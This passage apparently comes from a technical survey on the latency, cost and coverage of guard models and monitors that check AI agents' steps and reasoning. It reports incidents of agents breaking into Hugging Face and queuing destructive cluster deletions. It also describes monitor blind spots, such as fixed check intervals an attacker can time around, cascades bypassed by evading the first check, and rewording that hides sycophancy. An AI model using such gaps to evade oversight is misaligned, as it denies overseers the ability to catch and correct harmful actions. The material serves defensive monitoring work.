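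Yan and colleagues had a label for each trace but none for individual windows, so they used multiple-instance learning, in which a model learns from labelled groups without being told which members account for each label. In each round, OwlSight reads up to four windows of a long trace. Early in training, these come from the start, the end and two points in between. Later, the software picks two windows that scored highly before and two that it has rarely used.

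The trace's score is the average of its two highest window scores, so a trace with window scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would score 0.8. Training adjusts the monitor to bring this score closer to the correct label, and only the top two windows affect the update. When OwlSight is in use, it reads every window and combines the scores in the same way.

Averaging the scores of two windows, like requiring two flagged chunks, reduces false alarms but weakens evidence that appears in only one. If one window scores 0.9 and all the others score 0.1, the trace scores only 0.5. Training on four windows can also miss evidence in the longest traces. If none of the four contains the relevant passage, the monitor learns to raise its score for harmless text.

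Training on windows instead of the whole trace reduced peak memory use by 25% to 49% at lengths where both were possible. Whole-trace training ran out of memory at about 208,000 tokens on a single H200 chip, while training on windows still worked at about 256,000.

Yan and colleagues tested OwlSight on almost 16,000 traces in 11 categories, including deception, privacy leaks and sabotage. The score is the share of positive cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears, so a monitor that gets 83% of each right scores about 69 out of 100. OwlSight averaged 69.6 with specific descriptions and 66.8 with general ones. The best general-purpose model, Qwen3.8-Flash, scored 68.3 and 55.1 respectively, and the best guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, scored 48.8 and 40.8.

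The comparison with guard models is not entirely fair, because the researchers gave those guards only the first 16,000 characters of each prompt (about 4,000 tokens), and some of their errors may come from truncation. The averages also combine short and long traces, and the long ones fall in only a few categories. OwlSight did very well on one of these, sandbagging (96.8 and 87.5), in which a model deliberately underperforms. It did poorly on another, reward hacking (18.0 and 40.9), in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. The windows can evidently work, but these results don't show how much accuracy depends on length.

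OwlSight scores finished traces. An operator could run it on each window as soon as the main model completes it, but each new window can add as many as 26,880 tokens, which take about nine minutes to write at 50 tokens a second. That is too slow to protect someone reading the text as the model writes it, but it may be fast enough to stop an agent that works for hours or days. Yan and colleagues cite OpenAI's analysis of an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that monitoring the agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

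### Who can read the reasoning

All these methods need the reasoning text. The company that develops a model can read it, as can anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. Other customers depend on what the provider returns. Claude Code and Codex encrypt the reasoning, so a business that uses them can check the tool calls and answers but has to rely on Anthropic or OpenAI to check the raw reasoning. If a provider returns a summary of the reasoning, the guard can check only the summary. *ReasoningShield* describes almost all providers as showing their models' reasoning to users, which is out of date.

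Even with full access, a guard can find only what the model writes down. Yan and colleagues used a language model to reword the traces more neutrally without changing their meaning. OwlSight's average score with specific descriptions fell only from 69.6 to 63.5, but its score in the sycophancy category, which covers giving in to outside pressure, fell from about 75 to 34.

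## How much delay does a check at every step add?

A blocking check can add anywhere from less than a millisecond to more than five seconds to an agent's step, according to measurements published in 2026. Much of the difference comes from how much text the guard generates before the agent can continue. Nearly all the tests used short transcripts, so delays in long sessions could be considerably longer.

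### The parts of a guard call

The time for one guard call has four parts:

delay = network + queue + (tokens to read / reading speed) + (tokens to write / writing speed)

Network time is how long it takes for the text to reach the guard and the verdict to come back. It is close to zero if the guard runs on the same machine as the agent's software, but a hosted service may add tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

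Queueing time depends on how many agents share the guard. Suppose a check takes 1.5 seconds and an agent works for 3.5 seconds between checks. A guard that handles one request at a time can keep up with three such agents, which together need 4.5 seconds of checking every 5 seconds, but a fourth would overload it. Most serving software processes several requests together, which raises capacity but can slow each request.

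Reading time grows with the length of the transcript. A guard that reads 10,000 tokens a second would take 0.08 seconds to read an 800-token input. It would take about 12 seconds to read the roughly 119,000 tokens that precede the median step in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions. The longer read would probably take even more time than that, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so part of the work grows with the square of the length.

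A guard that stores its earlier computation, as a streaming guard does, would need only about 0.09 seconds to read the new text at the median step. It can reuse that computation only while the earlier text stays the same, so it has to start again if it reads a compacted version of the session.

A model takes much longer to write a token than to read one. It can process many input tokens at once, but it writes one token at a time because each depends on the ones before it. At 50 tokens a second, a three-token label takes 0.06 seconds to write and a 200-token explanation takes 4 seconds.

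*RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on ordinary chat requests and responses. Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, wrote about three tokens and took 29 milliseconds. GuardReasoner, a guard of the same size that writes out its reasoning before the label, wrote 285 tokens and took 792 milliseconds.

Their own guard, RealGuard, reasons without writing the reasoning down. It feeds its internal state back in as the next input up to six times, then writes its labels in about 15 tokens. This took 27 to 57 milliseconds, depending on model size. The 8-billion-parameter version also had a slightly higher average F1 than GuardReasoner, 84.9 against 84.0.

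### Measurements on agents

*Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter guard that reviews each action an agent proposes and decides whether to run it, ask the user or refuse. The guard took 1.57 seconds per step and wrote 78 tokens on average, including a reason for its decision. Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds on the same hardware. Without a guard, the agent, which used GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds per step.

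StepGuard, another guard with 4 billion parameters, also writes an analysis before its label. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had it check every tool call in AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks. Each check took 0.6 seconds, and the checks made up 7.2% of the total task time, which implies that a whole task took about 35 seconds.

Guards with a narrower job can be much faster. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, trained a 142-million-parameter classifier called AgentRedGuard to find commands hidden in tool results. It took a median of 39 milliseconds on one CPU core of an Apple processor. Fixed rules are faster still. The rules in *AgentWall* (2026), which allow or block tool calls on a user's own computer, took 0.2 milliseconds on average. An activation probe can also be fast because the main model has already done most of the computation. Llorente-Saguer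 (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, puts the extra time at about 4 milliseconds, but tested only single prompts in English.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest range of delays in a single study. It tested six guards on an agent that controls a simulated household robot. A purely rule-based guard added almost no time per episode, and fine-tuned classifiers added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds. Guards that used a general-purpose language model took longer. One that had several model agents debate each instruction added 9.7 seconds, and one that reasoned about every movement added 22.8.

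In the table, "not named" means that the source reports the time without naming the machine.

| Guard | Time | Hardware | What the guard read | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWall's fixed rules | 0.0002 s per call | A Mac | One tool call | *AgentWall* |
| AgentRedGuard | 0.039 s per tool result | One Apple processor core | A tool result, in a 512-token window | Dingeto and Leeney |
| RealGuard, 1 to 8 billion parameters | 0.027 to 0.057 s per input | Not named | Chat texts, in batches of eight | Liu and colleagues |
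| GuardReasoner 8B | 0.792 s per input | Not named | Chat texts, in batches of eight | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.15 s per step | One A40 GPU | Steps from short agent runs | Chen and colleagues |
| Safety Sentry | 1.57 s per step | One A40 GPU | Steps from short agent runs | Chen and colleagues |
| StepGuard | 0.60 s per call | Not named | A tool call and the steps before it | Zheng and colleagues |
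| Six guards for household robots | 0 to 22.8 s per episode | Not named | Instructions, plans or single movements | Wang and colleagues |

These figures don't show which guard is fastest. Safety Sentry and StepGuard are the same size, but Safety Sentry produced about 50 tokens a second and StepGuard about 326, probably in large part because of differences in hardware and serving software. Llama Guard 3 took 29 milliseconds in one study and 150 in another, while Dingeto and Leeney put it at 25 to 50 on a third setup. Times per episode also can't be compared directly with times per check, since an episode may include many checks. If the batch measurements divide the time for eight inputs by eight, a single request would take longer than the time listed in the table.

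The inputs were also short. Safety Sentry's timing test averaged about 5.5 steps per case (277 steps in 50 cases), and StepGuard made about four checks per task. AgentRedGuard's window holds 512 tokens, so it would have to read the average tool result in the production data described earlier in 28 chunks. At 39 milliseconds per chunk, checking them one after another would take about 1.1 seconds, and checking them in large batches would take roughly half that.

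### A session of 200 steps

The table multiplies the times for Safety Sentry, Llama Guard 3 and the GPT-5.5 agent by different session lengths. The shortest is the median in Zhu and colleagues' data, and the longest is about the length that 1% of their sessions exceeded.

| Steps | Agent alone | Added by Safety Sentry | Added by Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 56 s | 24 s | 2 s |
| 200 | 750 s | 314 s | 30 s |
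| 1,100 | 69 min | 29 min | 3 min |

Over 200 steps, Safety Sentry would lengthen a 12.5-minute run to almost 18 minutes. A developer watching the screen would notice the extra five minutes, but they would matter much less in a run left overnight. The same delay also matters less when the agent is slow. In *CORA* (2026), a phone-operating agent took 20.5 seconds per step without a guard and 21.4 with one, an increase of 4%.

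The table assumes that a check takes as long at step 200 as at step 5. That would be far too optimistic for a guard that rereads everything. If each step adds 900 tokens, the transcript reaches 180,000 tokens by the end, and the guard reads about 18 million tokens over the session. At 10,000 tokens a second, reading alone would take 30 minutes, more than twice the agent's own working time. With stored computation, it would take 18 seconds. (The next section covers what all this reading costs.)

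Blocked actions add further delay because the agent has to plan again. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes TRIAD, a system that gives the agent feedback on risky plans and lets it revise them. TRIAD raised the average step time from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds, including revisions, and the worst overhead was 24 seconds. The largest delays usually came when the context was long and the system had used all its allowed attempts.

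False alarms can slow an agent down even if the guard is fast. In the AgentDojo test, the agent made 5.9 guarded calls per task with a guard called ShieldAgent and 4.2 with StepGuard. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the difference, but extra attempts after blocked calls are a likely cause.

### Which checks have to block

An operator can hide much of the delay by running checks alongside other work. Suppose an agent starts a file search that takes 5 seconds, and the guard takes 1.57 seconds to check the call. If both start together and the software withholds the result until the guard clears the call, the check adds no waiting time. This is safe only if the call can't do harm before the guard finishes. Searching local files is usually harmless, but opening a web page may not be, because the address can carry a stolen password to an attacker.

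The operator can also check a tool result while the agent plans its next step. The agent reads the result immediately, but the software holds the next tool call until the guard has finished. In the Safety Sentry example, the agent plans for 3.75 seconds and the check takes 1.57 seconds, so the check would finish before the plan was ready. If the guard finds a hidden command, the software has to discard the plan and remove the result from the agent's context. Dingeto and Leeney's guard instead filters each result before the agent reads it, which is simpler and adds only 39 milliseconds.

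A check on a proposed action can overlap less with the agent's work. The guard can read the earlier transcript while the agent is still writing, but it can't judge an email before the agent has filled in the recipient. The agent then has to wait for the verdict if no one can undo the action, such as sending a message, paying a bill, publishing a file or deleting data that has no backup. It should also wait before turning off logging or deleting the backups, because either can make later mistakes impossible to find or reverse.

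Reversible actions can go ahead while a check runs in the background. If an agent edits code under version control, for example, a developer can restore the old version after an alert. But during a 24-second check, an agent that takes 3.75 seconds per step could complete six more steps, and some of that work may depend on the bad edit. The operator can limit the damage by holding the next irreversible action until all earlier checks have finished.

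Making the agent wait for a check only before important actions greatly reduces the delay. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests tool-using agents against manipulative conversations, includes a guard that makes one model call for each action that would change data. Its two versions added an average of 0.69 and 0.91 calls per episode, and never more than six. At Safety Sentry's speed, 0.91 calls would take about 1.4 seconds. If only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its customers' agents, a 200-step session would need one or two of these checks, adding about 2.5 seconds instead of the 314 seconds added by checking every step.

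These savings depend on sorting the actions quickly and correctly. Fixed rules can do this almost instantly when each tool has one clear purpose, such as "send email". A command line is harder because the same tool can list a folder or erase it. In one of AgentWall's tests, the rules blocked the deletion of a temporary test folder instead of prompting the user. That error was safe, but the rules could also miss a harmful command written in an unfamiliar form. Claude Code also lets some steps skip its classifier.

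When a guard checks also affects how soon it can stop a bad run. In the household-robot tests, Llama Guard stopped attacks after 2% to 6% of the normal running time when it read only the text of the instruction, compared with 30% to 88% when it waited for the robot's plan. It missed a similar share of attacks either way. But these tests favour an early check because every attack began with a harmful instruction. An early check can't catch a mistake that an agent makes an hour into a harmless task.

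### When a slower guard is worth the wait

A fast guard is of little use if it misses the attacks an operator needs to catch. On tool calls taken from AgentDojo, where attackers hide commands in tool results, StepGuard had an F1 of 93%, while Llama Guard 3, which is faster, had 26%. When StepGuard checked every call, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 25% to 1%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On openly harmful tasks, however, Llama Guard 3 did better, with an F1 of 82% against 75%, so it might suit an operator worried mainly about such requests.

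A slower guard doesn't necessarily make better decisions. The slowest of the household-robot guards allowed the fewest harmful outcomes, about 6% compared with 48% without a guard, but it also stopped 91% of the safe instructions. AgentRedGuard is fast and reduced the attack success rate from about 87% to 11%, but it detects only commands hidden in tool results, and it was trained on data from the benchmark used to test it.

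A slower guard can also save time for the person who handles its alerts. Llama Guard 3 returns little more than "unsafe", so a reviewer has to read the transcript to find out why. Safety Sentry outputs a reason and, when it refers a step to the user, a question for them to answer. In the hotel example, the question could be whether the user wants to book a room or is still comparing prices. Over 200 steps, Safety Sentry adds 284 seconds more than Llama Guard 3, but a reviewer who saves a minute on each of five alerts would make up for the extra delay.

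The agent doesn't always have to wait for the full explanation. Safety Sentry reasons briefly, gives its decision, and then writes the reason for the user, so the software could release an approved action before that reason is written. Other guards give the label first. ThinkGuard, which Liu and colleagues also tested, produced its label in 38 milliseconds and its explanation in another 1.5 seconds. But reasoning written after the label can't improve the decision, and ThinkGuard's average F1 was about six points below RealGuard's.

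RealGuard generates an explanation only on request, using a separate small model that takes about a quarter of a second. *CORA* similarly runs its slow reasoning only on actions that its guard rejects. Those steps took 34 seconds on average.

A readable explanation can still be wrong. A language model rated 88% of the largest RealGuard model's explanations as acceptable, and its ratings matched human ratings in 95% of a sample. In one failure, a chatbot told a user that the heart drug digoxin could not be fatal. RealGuard labelled this dangerous answer harmless, and the explanation described it as "factual information". A reviewer who read only the explanation would probably have agreed.

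## How much does it cost to check every step?

At recent list prices, checking every step of a 200-step session can cost from one cent to more than six dollars. The cost depends on how much earlier text the guard rereads at each step and on the price per token.

### Counting the tokens

Suppose a session has T steps and each step adds n tokens to the transcript. If the guard reads only the new text, the total is:

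new text only = nT

If the guard reads the whole transcript every time, it reads n tokens at step 1, 2n at step 2 and so on up to Tn:

full rereading = n(1 + 2 + … + T) = nT(T + 1)/2

In a session of 200 steps of 500 tokens each, a guard model that reads only the new text at each step processes 100,000 tokens in total, while one that rereads the whole session at each step processes 10.05 million. For T steps of equal length, rereading multiplies the number of tokens billed by (T + 1)/2, which is about 100 for 200 steps and about 550 for 1,100 steps.

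Prompt caching lowers the price of the old text. If the provider charges a fraction c of the normal price for text the guard has already read, the cost in full-price tokens is:

full rereading with caching = nT + c × nT(T − 1)/2

When c is 0.1, this comes to 100,000 + 995,000, or about 1.1 million. The cost still grows with the square of the session's length.

The operator can also limit the guard to the last 8,000 tokens, which hold 16 of these steps. The guard then reads 68,000 tokens over the first 16 steps and 8,000 at each of the other 184, for a total of 1.54 million. If it instead reads the whole transcript but only at every tenth step, it reads 5,000 tokens, then 10,000, and so on up to 100,000, for a total of 1.05 million.

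| What the guard reads | 200 steps | 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | 100,000 | 550,000 |
| Whole transcript at every step | 10.05 million | 303 million |
| Whole transcript at every step, old text at a tenth of the price | 1.1 million (equivalent) | 31 million (equivalent) |
| Last 8,000 tokens at every step | 1.54 million | 8.7 million |
| Whole transcript at every tenth step | 1.05 million | 31 million |

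Caching and sliding windows don't combine well. A cache works only if the new prompt begins with the same text as the old one, and the beginning of a sliding window changes at every step. Every check is therefore billed at full price for all 8,000 tokens, which makes the window more expensive than cached rereading until the session reaches about 290 steps. Caching does work with checking only every tenth step, and that combination costs the equivalent of 195,000 tokens over 200 steps.

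These totals leave out the guard's instructions. If the instructions take up 1,000 tokens, 200 checks add 200,000 tokens at full price. That adds little to a total of 10 million, but it triples the cost of reading only new text.

Real coding sessions often involve more text per step. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach reports that building one website took 115 requests, with 13.64 million prompt tokens and 82,307 output tokens. That averages about 119,000 prompt tokens per request, nearly the same as the median Zhu and colleagues found. The agent read about 166 tokens for every token it wrote. A guard that read everything the agent read would also have to process 13.64 million tokens.

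### What the cheaper schedules miss

A guard that reads only the newest step misses the hotel booking. An 8,000-token window lets it compare nearby steps, but in the example the user's request drops out of the window after step 16. Attaching the request to every check fixes this and adds a few hundred tokens, but the guard would still miss links between distant steps, such as the one between the confidential file and the later email.

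Checking the whole transcript at every tenth step keeps all the evidence but delays the verdict. If the agent deletes a database at step 11, the guard doesn't see it until step 20. For the GPT-5.5 agent timed earlier, at 3.75 seconds per step, the delay is about 34 seconds. That is acceptable for an edit that a developer can undo, but too long for a payment. An attacker who knows the fixed interval can also time an action to fall just after a check. Random intervals remove that advantage at the same average cost, but most actions still run before the guard checks them.

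With cached rereading, the guard sees the whole transcript at every step, so it misses nothing because of the checking schedule, although relevant details can still be diluted in a long transcript. How much caching saves depends on how long the gaps between steps are. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a cache lasts five minutes, or an hour if the customer pays more to store the text. After a longer gap, the guard has to process the transcript again at full price or slightly more. The same is true after compaction.

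### What the tokens cost

Claude Haiku 5.5, a small hosted model that Anthropic recommends for tasks such as classification, cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens on November 13, 2026. Storing text in the five-minute cache cost $0.125 per million tokens and reading it back cost $0.01. These prices applied to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Longer prompts cost five times as much per token, including the first 100,000 tokens.

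The operator of a self-hosted guard pays for the machine by the minute rather than by the token. Metal Toad, a cloud consultancy, put the rate for running a customer's own model on Amazon Bedrock at $0.0785 per minute per unit of capacity in December 2025. If one unit is enough and reads 10,000 tokens a second without a break, the cost is $0.13 per million tokens. The reading speed is an assumption, and halving it would double the cost per token. The operator also pays for idle time, so a unit reserved for one agent through a 12.5-minute session costs $0.98 however little it reads, and a unit left on all day costs $113.

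The operator may pay less if someone else hosts the same guard. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list from August 2026 offers the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion parameters, at $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. To match that price, a rented unit would have to process almost 19,000 tokens a second around the clock. An operator with spare hardware could run the guard on that instead. TechInformed reported in November 2025 that this model fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, although a long transcript needs additional memory.

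Metered guardrail services usually charge by the character. In December 2024, AWS set the price of content filters at $0.15 per 1,000 text units (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*). A unit holds up to 1,000 characters, so this is $0.60 per million tokens at four characters per token. Adding a filter for topics that the operator forbids costs the same amount again. In July 2026, *Amazon Bedrock pricing* listed about €0.26 per 1,000 units for AWS's separate European cloud.

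The table applies these prices to the 200-step session. It leaves out the guard's instructions and output, and assumes the rented machine is always busy.

| What the guard reads | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Own model on a rented machine | Bedrock content filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.06 |
| Whole transcript at every step | $1.01 | $1.31 | $6.03 |
| Same, with caching | $0.11 | $0.01, if the machine has room to store the earlier computation | No cached price listed |
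| Last 8,000 tokens at every step | $0.15 | $0.20 | $0.92 |
| Whole transcript at every tenth step | $0.11 | $0.14 | $0.63 |

Microsoft bills Azure's text checks in records of up to 1,000 characters and rounds up, so a 200-character tool call costs as much as a 1,000-character one. An undated guide by Turbo360, which sells software for managing Azure costs, lists a price of $0.38 per 1,000 records. At that price, rereading the whole transcript at every step of the example session would cost about $15. In August 2026, Google Cloud listed *Model Armor* at $0.10 per million tokens, after 2 million free tokens a month. This matches Haiku's uncached price, but Model Armor's injection filter would stop covering the whole transcript at step 132, when the transcript passes 65,536 tokens.

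The guard's output affects the total cost mainly when the guard reads little. If it writes 78 tokens per step, as Safety Sentry does, the output adds $0.008 at Haiku's price. That nearly doubles the cost for a guard that reads only new text, but adds less than 1% for one that rereads earlier text without caching.

Auditing the transcript once, after the session ends, is cheaper still. Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait, so Haiku could read the whole transcript for half a cent. Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model, could do it for 20 cents, less than twice the cost of having Haiku check every step with caching. With either model, the operator would learn about a bad action only after the session.

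### The guard's share of the bill

The agent also rereads the transcript, usually at a higher price than the guard. If both read the same text with caching, cached text makes up most of each bill, so the ratio of the bills is close to the ratio of the cached prices. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens for Opus 5.5 and $0.01 for Haiku 5.5, so a Haiku guard should add roughly 5% to an Opus agent's bill.

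The next table shows this calculation for the 200-step session, assuming that the agent writes 100 of the 500 tokens in each step and the guard writes only a label.

| Agent's model | Agent's bill | Added by a Haiku 5.5 guard | Added by a guard running on the agent's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $3.79 | 3% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.89 | 4% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1.45 | 8% | 86% |
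| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.12 | 92% | 92% |

A guard as capable as the agent therefore nearly doubles the bill, because it reads nearly all the same text at the same price. If it also writes as much reasoning as the agent does, the bill doubles. An operator might still want a guard this capable, because in the Gemini tests described earlier, the cheapest model missed far more of the attacks in very long inputs than the larger models did.

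A cheap guard can also become expensive if the operator sets it up carelessly. Without caching, the Haiku guard adds 35% to the Opus agent's bill instead of 4%. Sending the whole transcript to Bedrock's content filter at every step would cost twice as much as running the agent.

Haiku's higher price above 100,000 tokens has a similar effect in longer sessions. At the median step in Zhu and colleagues' data, the guard would read about 119,000 old tokens and 900 new ones. With caching, this would cost about 0.65 cents at the higher price, or 23% of the 2.8 cents it would cost an Opus 5.5 agent to read the same text. Trimming a sixth of the transcript would bring the prompt under 100,000 tokens and cut the guard's cost by more than 80%.

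### What developers disclose

The clearest published figure on how much compute a developer devotes to safety checks comes from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025), which reports that "safety reasoning" used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. Safety Reasoner, an internal model, does this reasoning by checking content against a written policy. The 16% is the top of a range, and it comes from launches, when OpenAI often starts with stricter policies and uses more compute to apply them. The model also checks images and video, so we can infer little about agents in particular from this figure. To limit the overhead, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner checks, and runs some of its checks in the background.

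OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, estimates that its new system for monitoring agents adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. The overhead varies substantially between workloads. Classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. OpenAI requires this monitoring for training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all tool use by its Astra model.

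The 16% figure is a share of total compute, while the 20% figure is an addition to the monitored compute, so the two don't show a rise. An extra 20% is about 17% of the monitored compute and the addition combined. If OpenAI monitored only half of its compute, the addition would be about 10% of the original total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its compute it monitors. A spokesperson said that the figure reflected internal research and that customers would not pay for it.

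Two weeks later, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all customers' use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the compute cost as "significant" but gives no number. The overhead may well be different for customers' sessions than for training runs, because they differ in length and in how often something looks suspicious.

Analysts at Barclays applied the 20% to the whole industry. As Zhao Ying reports in *The Market Significance of "AI Safety"* (2026), they expect monitoring to cost about $44 billion in 2027, on top of $246 billion of other computing. They assume that almost every model will be above OpenAI's capability threshold by then and that every company will monitor all inference and most training at OpenAI's rate. Because the forecast scales up one company's rough estimate, it is better evidence of how much money could be involved than of what companies will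 spend.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports a share of the computing that Anthropic used for research and development in one week. That share doesn't measure the cost of running guards, because it includes other safety work and the total leaves out the computing that serves customers. Anthropic has also stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for its classifier's tokens, so it now pays for them itself.

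Companies would have to record their computing in the same categories for their numbers to be comparable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a log of every workload at an AI company, with its computing time and purpose, and monitoring as one of the categories. The log is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, but it would also show how much computing time each company uses for checks.

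### What false alarms cost

Token prices don't include the effects of what happens after the guard flags an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode's full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls in a sample of work by Anthropic employees. At that rate, checking 200 harmless calls in a session would produce 0.8 false alarms on average. If the errors were independent, 55% of such sessions would have at least one.

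A false alarm is cheap when the agent can recover by itself. It usually adds one retry, in which the agent receives the refusal and looks for another approach. Halfway through the example session, an extra step by an Opus 5.5 agent costs about 1.5 cents.

Human review is much more expensive. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour and spends two minutes on each alert, each false alarm costs $2. An average of 0.8 false alarms per session would therefore cost $1.60, about 14 times as much as running the Haiku guard with caching. At a false positive rate of 5%, each session would produce ten false alarms, which would cost $20 to review, about seven times the cost of the agent.

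Whether a more expensive guard is worth its cost depends on who handles the false alarms. Replacing the Haiku guard with one that runs on Opus 5.5 adds about $2.40 per session. If a person reviews the alarms, the switch pays for itself by preventing 1.2 false alarms per session, which means lowering the false positive rate by 0.6 percentage points over 200 checks. If the agent handles the alarms by itself, the same improvement saves less than two cents.

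When OpenAI's monitoring system raises a serious alert, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. If one person from each team spends that half hour on a false alarm, at $100 an hour each, it costs $150. A pause also leaves the work unfinished and may leave expensive hardware idle.

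Repeated false alarms can end a session. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, and the run ends if no user is there. At an error rate of 0.4%, three independent errors in a row would be extremely rare, but an agent that needs a particular command may try several versions of it, and the guard may block each one for the same mistaken reason. An Opus 5.5 agent that stops at step 150 has already used about $1.80 of computing. The developer probably loses more by finding an overnight job unfinished in the morning.

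### What a missed action costs

A single missed action can cost more than many thousands of checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. The agent had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. If they had destroyed, say, ten hours of work on 300 GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour, the loss would have been $9,000, enough to run the cached Haiku guard on about 80,000 sessions of 200 steps.

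Losses from a security incident can be much larger than the value of the damaged work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI suspended some uses of its frontier models in its research clusters, and later paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays" but gives no amount. Test results suggesting that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities also contributed to the slowdown.

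In principle, an operator can compare the two sides directly. A guard is worth its cost if:

g + f × h < p × r × L

Here g is the cost of running the guard for one session, f is the number of false alarms and h is the cost of each. On the other side, p is the chance that the session contains a costly irreversible action, r is the chance that the guard stops it, and L is the loss if nothing stops it.

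Suppose a guard stops 80% of the actions that would cause the $9,000 loss. If the agent resolves false alarms by itself, the Haiku guard costs about 12 cents per session and breaks even when one session in 58,000 contains such an action. If a person reviews the 0.8 false alarms per session, it breaks even at one session in 4,200, or one in 360 if the false positive rate is 5%. The false positive rate and how the operator handles alarms affect the break-even point far more than the price of tokens.

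Published data don't provide reliable values for the right-hand side. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls are irreversible, but that figure includes many ordinary emails, so it can't serve as p. Anthropic measured how often sessions contained serious unintended harm, but only among sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, where harm is presumably much more common than usual. It tested r on only 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions.

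L varies even more, because the same command may erase a scratch file in one company and customer records in another. Companies rarely publish what an incident cost them, and the average may depend on a few disasters that no sample of ordinary sessions contains. Some of the loss can also fall on outsiders, such as people whose records leak, so an operator that counts only its own losses will spend less on checks than would be best for everyone affected.

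Even good estimates of these values would only show whether one guard is worth running. To choose the best level of spending, an operator also needs to know how much r rises with more spending, for example by moving from an 8,000-token window to the whole transcript, or from Haiku to Opus. Measuring that would mean running several guards and schedules on the same long sessions and recording both the harmful actions they stop and the harmless ones they block. The tests by Chen, Wang, Kramár and their colleagues each cover part of this, but none measures detection and total cost together on real sessions of hundreds of steps.

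## Can a cheap first check make full coverage affordable?

An operator can check every step at low cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier sees everything and escalates only the doubtful cases to an expensive one. Anthropic has used a cascade to screen chats for help with weapons, which added about 1% to compute costs. The saving would probably be smaller in long agent sessions, and most published tests cover prompts and chats rather than agents' actions.

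### What a cascade costs and what it misses

The average cost of a check is:

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Here c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ the cost of the expensive one, and f the share of cases the cheap check escalates. *StepShield* applies this formula to agents. Its fixed rules, which it treats as free, settle about 74% of steps, and a language-model judge handles the rest at $0.0003 each. Over 200 steps, the judge would cost about 1.5 cents instead of 6.

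The cost depends mainly on how many harmless steps the first check flags, because most steps are harmless. When *StepShield* raised the share of misbehaving agents from 1% to 20%, the escalated share rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%.

A low escalation rate doesn't help much if the first check is fairly expensive. Suppose the first check costs a third as much as the second and escalates 10% of cases. The cascade then costs 43% as much as running the second check on everything. Even with no escalations, the cost would fall only to 33%.

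Cascades also reduce false alarms, because both checks must flag a harmless session to raise one. In the earlier example of 20 unsafe and 980 safe sessions, a single guard raised 49 false alarms. Suppose a cheap first check escalates 18 of the unsafe sessions and 98 of the safe ones. If the expensive classifier then clears 90% of those 98, about 10 false alarms remain.

The expensive classifier never receives the two unsafe sessions that the cheap check let pass, so the cascade catches at most 18 of the 20, however accurate the classifier is. An attacker who can reliably evade the cheap check doesn't need to evade the classifier. Operators therefore set the cheap check to escalate readily and accept many false positives from it.

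### Activation probes

As a language model reads or writes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, that represents the token in the context of everything before it. An activation probe reads these numbers instead of the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations. Training on labelled examples sets w and b without changing the main model. A sigmoid function then turns the score into a probability.

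Probes take little compute because they read values the main model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. This comparison leaves out the guard computation that grows with the length of the text.

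The advantage is even larger in a long session, because a probe reuses the agent's own computation and doesn't have to reread the transcript. At each step, it would score only the new text, as long as the software kept a running score.

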